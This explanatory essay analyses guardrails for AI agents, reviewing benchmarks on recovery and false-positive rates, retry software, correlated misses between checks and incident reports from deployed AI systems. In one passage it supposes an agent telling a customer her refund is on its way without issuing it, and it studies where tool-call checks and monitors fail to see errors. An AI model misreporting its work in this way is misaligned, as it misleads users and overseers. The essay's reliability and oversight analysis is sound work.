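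Pandya and colleagues trained a small Llama model to estimate Q by letting it drive a simulated car and measuring the results. The car moves at constant speed along a track with two obstacles. At each step, the model receives a text description of the distances and angles and chooses left, straight or right. In the main test, each model did all the steering.

| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
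|---|---|---|
| Ideal guardrail with exact coordinates | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Llama trained on the ideal guardrail's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| The new guardrail, ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama trained on a judge's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

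Even the ideal guardrail failed in 13.2% of runs, presumably because failure was unavoidable from some starting positions. ReGuard came fairly close to the ideal guardrail. The comparison with the large general models is weak, though, because they had no training on this track and GPT-5 used minimal reasoning.

The two Llama models that learned from another system's feedback make a better comparison because they used the same training method. One learned from the ideal guardrail's choices, and the other from a judge model's assessments of whether each move would keep the car safe. The model trained on the judge's feedback had a success rate about 37 points lower, which is good evidence that this judge was poor at predicting consequences.

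ReGuard was less impressive at spotting dangerous moves. It wrongly flagged only about 1% of the moves from which the car could still have been saved, but it missed 44% of the moves from which its own steering couldn't recover. Pandya and colleagues explain that it overestimates its ability to save the car.

They also tested ReGuard as a guardrail for three other models, taking over only when it predicted a failure. It achieved the highest success rate with all three. For comparison, they trained a classifier on 200,000 labelled steps to predict whether the next move would cause a crash. This classifier could only stop the car, so it prevented crashes without getting more cars to the goal. Adding a model that could steer the car to safety hardly helped, because the classifier's warnings often came too late.

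In another test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a language model playing a human driver. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, with advice on 62% of the steps. But ReGuard's prompt included the correct move, so the test measured how well it could persuade the driver rather than whether it could work out the move itself.

The driving results don't generalise far beyond the test conditions. Pandya and colleagues call the track "a standard toy problem" and say they aren't suggesting that language models should drive cars. The obstacles never moved, the physics had no randomness, and the text gave accurate distances. The guardrail has no formal guarantee, and it needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably and a definition of safety that stays fixed.

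The shopping test is closer to the refund agent but very small. ReGuard stayed within the budget for seven of eight carts, the same as GPT-4o, while the untrained version of its model did so for five. In the cart described above, a short program that removed the five most expensive items would have done just as well. To learn when a refusal is harmful, a guardrail would need a simulator that predicts what customers do after the shop wrongly turns them away, which is much harder to build than a track with two obstacles.

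## How many failures guardrails remove

A guardrail can stop a mistake without helping the customer. If the shop's software blocks a refund for the other Maria Lopez's order and the agent then gives up, the shop keeps its money, but the woman with the broken kettle still gets nothing. A more useful measure is the recovery rate, the share of otherwise failing runs that a guardrail turns into successes. Guardrails also cause false positives, in which they block or change correct actions or outputs.

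Suppose an agent succeeds on a share a of its tasks without a guardrail. If the guardrail recovers a share r of the failures, and false positives ruin a share f of the successes, the new success rate is

a′ = a + r(1 − a) − f a

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, measured both r and f on simulated office work.

### Thirty of 151 failures

The benchmark has 580 scenarios from six fields, including customer service, email, calendars and finance. Each scenario contains a request, one to seven tools, simulated results for those tools, and an answer key that lists the right tool calls in order. In one scenario, a customer asks for every order from the past 30 days with its tracking number. The agent has to identify the customer, find today's date, work out the date range, and then request the orders.

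In 182 scenarios, the researchers made a tool's result harder to handle. Some of these changes are deliberate attacks, but the rest imitate ordinary problems such as error messages, missing fields, very long results or several matching records. One version of the order request returns only three of the five orders but still gives the total as five. A good agent reports the three and points out the discrepancy.

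Naik and colleagues ran six models in three frameworks (ready-made harnesses), LlamaIndex, LangChain and Vectara. An agent passed only if its tool calls and final answer were both right. Average scores ranged from 63.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 74.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, both on Vectara. Switching frameworks changed each model's average by at most 3.7 points.

The researchers then added guardrails in LlamaIndex. Before any tool call runs, three checks are applied to it and the conversation so far. One compares the arguments with the tool's schema and the context, which would catch a missing customer number. Another checks whether the agent skipped a required tool, and the third checks for redundant or irrelevant calls. If any check fails, the agent receives an explanation and can revise its plan. If the problem remains after two retries, the software permanently blocks the call and alerts a person.

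With Claude Opus 4.5, the checks had this effect:

| Result without the checks | Scenarios | Successes with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 151 | 30 |
| Success | 429 | 427 |

The recovery rate was 19.9% and the false-positive rate was 0.5%, so overall success rose from 74.0% to 78.8%. The 95% confidence intervals are about 14% to 27% for recovery and about 0.1% to 1.7% for false positives.

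Guardrails are worthwhile only while the gain from removing failures, r(1 − a), exceeds the loss from false positives, f a. At the measured rates, these checks would help any agent that succeeds less than about 98% of the time without them. If the true false-positive rate is 1.7%, that limit falls to about 92%. A shop with a very good agent would therefore need to know the false-positive rate much more precisely than 429 scenarios allow.

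Opus was also among the models that benefited most. Its success rate rose by 4.8 percentage points, a net reduction of 18% in its failures. GPT-5.2 Pro gained 2.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro about 2.9, so the checks removed only about a tenth of their failures. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 7.7 points, which cut its failures by about a fifth.

Naik and colleagues also tried replacing the checks with safety instructions in the prompt. This hardly changed the results for the strongest models (+0.4 points for Opus, +0.3 for Gemini and −0.3 for GPT-5.2 Pro). DeepSeek gained 5.5 points from the instructions, which was most of what it gained from the checks. The paper's comparison of the two methods implies that Opus gained 5.7 points from the checks, but its scenario counts give 4.8.

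### When there is no call to check

All three checks run only when the agent proposes a tool call. For every model in the study, the most common failure was leaving out a required call, which made up 36% to 57% of the classified failures.

The checks can still catch some omissions. If the refund agent calls `issue_refund` without looking up the order, the software can hold the refund and report the missing lookup. But the agent might instead make no calls and tell the customer that her kettle doesn't qualify. Or it might look up the order, never issue the refund, and tell her that the money is on its way. The checks never run in either case, because the mistake is in the reply.

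By a rough estimate from the published scores, about 94 of Opus's 151 failures in LlamaIndex were either omissions or faulty answers. Opus made the right tool calls in about 475 of the 580 scenarios but passed only 429, so about 46 scenarios failed because of the final answer. In the other 105 failures, the tool calls were wrong. If 46% of those were omissions, as the paper's breakdown for Opus suggests, that adds about 48.

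That leaves about 57 failures with a visibly wrong call, such as the wrong tool, a bad argument or a pointless repeat. If all 30 recoveries came from this group, they would make up just over half of it, but some probably came from omissions that a later call revealed. Naik and colleagues don't break down the recoveries by type.

A guardrail on the reply could close part of the gap. For example, Wang and Huang's harness for small models prevents a run from ending while a required file is missing. This kind of guardrail needs a list of what finished work must contain, which is easy to write for a refund but hard for a request like "sort out my calendar for next week".

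### Who wrote the answer key

Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios and answer keys, scored the agents and ran all three checks. The checks are model-based guardrails because a language model produces their verdicts, although Naik and colleagues describe them as "rule-based".

The overlap probably makes the checks look better than they are. For example, if Sonnet tends to treat a conflict check as necessary before an agent creates any calendar event, the answer key will include that call, the guardrail will recommend it, and the judge will give credit for it, even if some users wouldn't care. With a weaker agent, some of the gain may also come simply from getting advice from a stronger model.

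The researchers had at least two people review each scenario and kept only those that both approved. The judge's verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 56 of 60 sampled cases. But the researchers removed scenarios with several equally valid solutions, because these made the scoring unstable. Real requests often have several valid solutions, and a guardrail that checks for one particular sequence of calls would probably raise more false alarms on them.

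The paper doesn't report rerunning the unguarded agent as a control. In such a rerun, chance would turn some failures into successes and, on average, the same number of successes into failures. With guardrails, 30 failures became successes and only two successes became failures, so if the researchers reran all 580 scenarios, chance can explain only a few of the recoveries.

Two changes among 429 successes is surprisingly few for a fresh run, though. The models ran at their default temperatures, and in Liu and Han's study of coding agents, identical runs gave different results on 13% of hard tasks. Naik and colleagues describe the two lost successes as "incorrectly blocked", so they may have counted only losses caused by the guardrail and left out those due to chance. In that case, the 30 recoveries may include some that were due to chance. If one in ten of the failures would have succeeded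 on a second attempt anyway, 15 of the 30 recoveries would have happened without the checks.

Single runs also can't distinguish erratic failures from consistent ones. The 20% recovery rate covers both kinds, so the rate for erratic failures alone could be higher or lower.

Seven of the eight authors work for Vectara, which sells one of the three platforms in the test and benefits from evidence that agents need guarding and that guarding works. Still, 20% is a modest figure for a vendor trying to impress customers. Mozilla.ai tested off-the-shelf guardrail models for its post *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* and got less encouraging results, finding "critical gaps" in how well they protect tool calls.

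### From 53% to 99%

Antoine Zambelli, an AI director at Texas Instruments, reports a far larger effect. *Forge* (Zambelli, 2026), the summary of a conference demonstration, reports that a model with eight billion parameters reached 99% on multi-step tasks with his guardrail software. The summary does not give the model's score without the software, but in *Show HN*, his launch post on the forum Hacker News, Zambelli claims that the score rose from about 53% to about 99%.

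The starting point varies between versions of *forge*. It is about 38% on the package page for version 0.4.0, while the documentation for version 0.7.0 describes a rise from "single digits" to 84% on a larger set of 26 scenarios. The tests changed between versions, so these figures don't contradict each other, but they give no basis for treating 53% as a general property of small models.

The guardrails mostly deal with the form of tool calls. The software checks that the requested tool exists and that the request has the right structure. If the model wrote a valid request in the wrong format, the software converts it. For other errors, it tells the model what went wrong and lets it try again. In Zambelli's example, an agent books a flight and then writes out the hotel booking as ordinary text instead of calling the booking tool. Without guardrails, the run ends with no hotel booked. Forge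 tells the model that it must call a tool, and the model does so.

These retry messages had the largest effect. When Zambelli switched them off, scores fell by 24 to 49 points, depending on the model. Switching off the part that handles tool errors lowered scores by about 10 points. Converting badly formatted requests and shortening the history made no significant difference in his tests.

Retrying failed steps can produce an improvement of this size when code can detect the failures. A 53% success rate on five-step tasks means that each step succeeds about 88% of the time, if the steps are independent. Suppose software detects every failed step and each new attempt also has an 88% chance of success. With two retries, a step fails 0.12³ of the time, or about 0.2%, and the five-step task succeeds about 99% of the time.

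Guardrails help much less when code can't detect the error. For example, Forge would let through a well-formed request to refund the wrong customer's order. Zambelli wrote in the discussion under his post that the software deals with executing tool calls, not with the quality of the model. On the 26-scenario tests for version 0.6.0 of Forge, the best setup with a small model on the user's own hardware scored 86.5% overall and 76% on the hardest group, which suggests that errors of judgement matter more as tasks get harder.

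The comparison also starts from an unusually minimal harness. Without the retry mechanism, every model, including the leading commercial ones, scored 0% on recovering from errors. Zambelli rightly calls this an "architectural absence", but many harnesses already send error messages back to the model. In his tests, Claude Sonnet scored 87.2% without the guardrails and 100% with them. A developer whose harness already handles errors should expect a smaller gain.

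Another of his results points to mechanical causes. The same model weights scored 7% with one serving program and 83% with another. The model's knowledge of the tasks was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from how the software passed requests to the model and interpreted its output.

Forge adds a tool called `respond`, which a small model has to call even to send a message to the user. A guardrail can then intercept that call when an agent is about to answer without having done the work, which could help with the omissions in Naik and colleagues' benchmark.

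### Two checks that miss the same failures

Developers who find that one check lets failures through often add another. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. In general, for two checks that each miss a share m,

P(both miss) = m² + ρ m(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checks miss exactly the same failures.

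| Correlation | Failures that both checks miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

When the correlation between two checks is 0.5, a failure that gets past one has a 55% chance of getting past the other, so adding the second check removes less than half of the failures that the first one misses.

Adding checks doesn't help with failures that they all miss for the same reason. Suppose 5% of the shop's failures come from wrong delivery records, which every check relies on, and each check also misses about 5% of the other failures at random. One check then misses about 10% of all failures, two miss 5.3% and three miss 5.0%. A fourth check would catch almost nothing more, but a second source for delivery dates could help a lot.

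False alarms accumulate across checks, as they do across the chunks of a long text. If each check wrongly flags 1% of correct actions, two independent checks flag about 2%. Correlation between the checks helps here, because checks that wrongly flag the same actions inconvenience fewer customers in total. At a correlation of 0.5, the pair flags about 1.5%.

Engineers relied on the independence assumption before language models existed, when they hoped to make software very reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. On a million test inputs, the individual versions were mostly very reliable, but they failed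 on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers working separately can make the same mistakes on them.

Language models share mistakes as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The paper finds that models' errors are substantially correlated, and more so when both models are accurate, come from the same developer or are built on the same base. It notes that some wrong answers may be closer to correct, which could lead better models to choose the same ones.

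This measure is most relevant to voting, since two models that make the same mistake will outvote one that doesn't. It is less informative about ρ, which depends on whether two checks miss the same failures at all, but the paper reports similar results with other measures of agreement. A team that uses one company's models for its agent, judge and second judge should at least expect ρ to be well above zero.

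Naik and colleagues' results show no obvious disadvantage to using one company's models for both the guardrail and the model it checks. Claude Sonnet's checks helped Claude Opus more than they helped the OpenAI and Google models. Opus may have understood or followed Sonnet's feedback better, or it may have made more of the kinds of mistakes that Sonnet can detect. Naik and colleagues didn't test a guardrail from another company, so there is no way to tell which.

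A miss rate of 10% is also optimistic for this kind of guardrail. If each layer recovers only 20% of the failures that reach it, eleven layers are needed to recover 90% of all failures, even if the layers are independent.

### A hundred steps with a guardrail

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes only about 37% of hundred-step tasks if its errors are independent. If a guardrail corrects a share r of the errors, the chance of success becomes

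P = (1 − 0.01(1 − r))¹⁰⁰

which is about 0.45 when r is 20% and 0.90 when r is 90%. Correcting a fifth of the errors still leaves an agent that fails more often than it succeeds.

False positives count at every step as well. If the guardrail also blocks a share f of the correct steps, and a block ends the task, the formula becomes

P = (0.99(1 − f) + 0.01r)¹⁰⁰

| Errors corrected | No correct steps blocked | 0.5% of correct steps blocked |
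|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 27% |
| 90% | 90% | 55% |

If the guardrail corrects 20% of wrong steps (r) and blocks 0.5% of correct ones (f), the agent does worse than the 37% it achieved without a guardrail. There are 99 correct steps for every wrong one, so blocking even 0.5% of them causes more failures than the corrections prevent. To improve on having no guardrail, it would have to block less than about 0.2% of correct steps.

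Naik and colleagues found these same two percentages, but as shares of whole scenarios, which averaged about two turns each. Nobody knows what the rates per step would be in a much longer task. A false block also might not end the task, since the agent may find another way or a person may approve the step. The calculation is a reason to measure false positives per step before adding guardrails to long tasks.

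The benchmark offers a small test of how errors build up. Opus succeeded in 82.3% of the scenarios that needed one turn and 51.2% of those that needed seven. If every turn had an independent 82.3% chance of success, only 26% of seven-turn scenarios would succeed. The actual decline is much smaller, perhaps because a scenario's difficulty doesn't come only from its length, or because the agent corrects some of its own errors. Few scenarios needed seven turns, so the 51.2% figure is rough.

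### Incidents in deployed systems

Benchmarks mostly test the agent, but faults in deployed systems often begin outside it. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) collected 150 incident reports, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. Every system had at least two interacting AI components, and every incident either affected users or required an engineer to respond.

| Where the failure began | Incidents | A typical cause |
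|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | An outdated search index |
| Generation | 31 | Invented content after poor search results |
| Tools | 29 | A slow service that holds everything up |
| Orchestration | 28 | Endless retries |
| Integration | 24 | Components that format data differently |

At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new model for turning documents into vectors. Nobody updated the model that did the same for users' questions. The average similarity between questions and documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the search still returned the usual number of documents. The language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant material for nine days, until a user complained. Each component worked as intended, and the fault was in the configuration that connected them.

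About half of the incidents (51%) were silent, meaning the system kept producing wrong output that passed its health checks. Engineers took 4.2 days on average to notice a silent failure and 12 minutes to notice a crash. In 22% of incidents, the output had a valid structure but the wrong meaning, so a schema check could not have caught it.

Reliability features can fail too. Retries produced most of the improvement in Forge, but in one of these incidents they cost a company $2,400 in a weekend. A tool had returned a malformed reply, and the software kept repeating the request without waiting longer between attempts or giving up.

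One incident that Paul and Nandy report can't have happened quite as they describe it, unless the software compared the numbers as text. They say a test for equality failed because a threshold of 0.85 became 0.85000000000000001 when it was passed between two programming languages. Both languages use the standard 64-bit format, in which those are the same number.

They then tested five kinds of protection in a system made up of a search engine, a language model and four tools. They introduced 23 faults, one for each type of failure in their collection, and ran each fault 100 times with and without each protection.

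| Protection | What it does | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Stops calling a component after repeated errors | Failures spread to 89% fewer components |
| Quality gate | Checks intermediate results, such as the relevance of documents | Caught 73% of silent failures |
| Isolation | Gives each component its own memory and usage limits | Failures affected 64% fewer requests |
| Semantic validator | Checks whether an output makes sense | Caught 81% of errors in meaning |
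| Typed interface | Enforces data formats between components | 92% fewer integration failures |

These numbers measure how well failures are detected and contained, so they can't be compared directly with a recovery rate of 20%, even though they look far better. A system that notices its documents are irrelevant still has to find relevant ones, and a failure that spreads to fewer components has still occurred. Paul and Nandy also report no false-positive rates, which matter because a quality gate could catch every failure by rejecting everything.

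Paul and Nandy also drew both the 23 faults and the protections from the same set of previously described incidents. Their quality gate, for example, rejects documents with an average similarity below 0.62, so a drop from 0.78 to 0.41 would trigger it. Because the gate checks only similarity, it would also catch a drop with an unforeseen cause. It would not catch a search that returned last year's refund policy, because an outdated policy can still match a customer's question well.

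Isolation and circuit breakers depend less on predicting failures because, like the shop's refund cap, they limit the damage whatever its cause. But a circuit breaker still needs a signal that something is wrong, and Paul and Nandy point out that most AI failures return a normal status code with degraded content.

Their test system seems to have been easier to repair than the real ones. It recovered from a fault in 8.4 minutes on average with three or more protections and 28.7 minutes with only basic monitoring, whereas engineers in the actual incidents needed days just to notice a silent failure. The researchers admit that basic monitoring is a naive comparison, since many teams already use retries with increasing delays. They also tested only one system, and it was not in live use.

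The quality gates also added about 120 milliseconds to each request, and Paul and Nandy suggest running them in the background when a fast response matters. A gate in the background can alert an engineer, but by then the user has already received the answer, and the shop's refund may already have reached the bank.

People can only inject faults that someone has thought of, but a study could come closer to testing guardrails against unforeseen ones. One team could write its guardrails using only the incidents up to a certain date, and another could test them on later incidents, counting false alarms as well as catches. The companies' 53 reports run from January 2024 to December 2025, so they could support a small version of that test.
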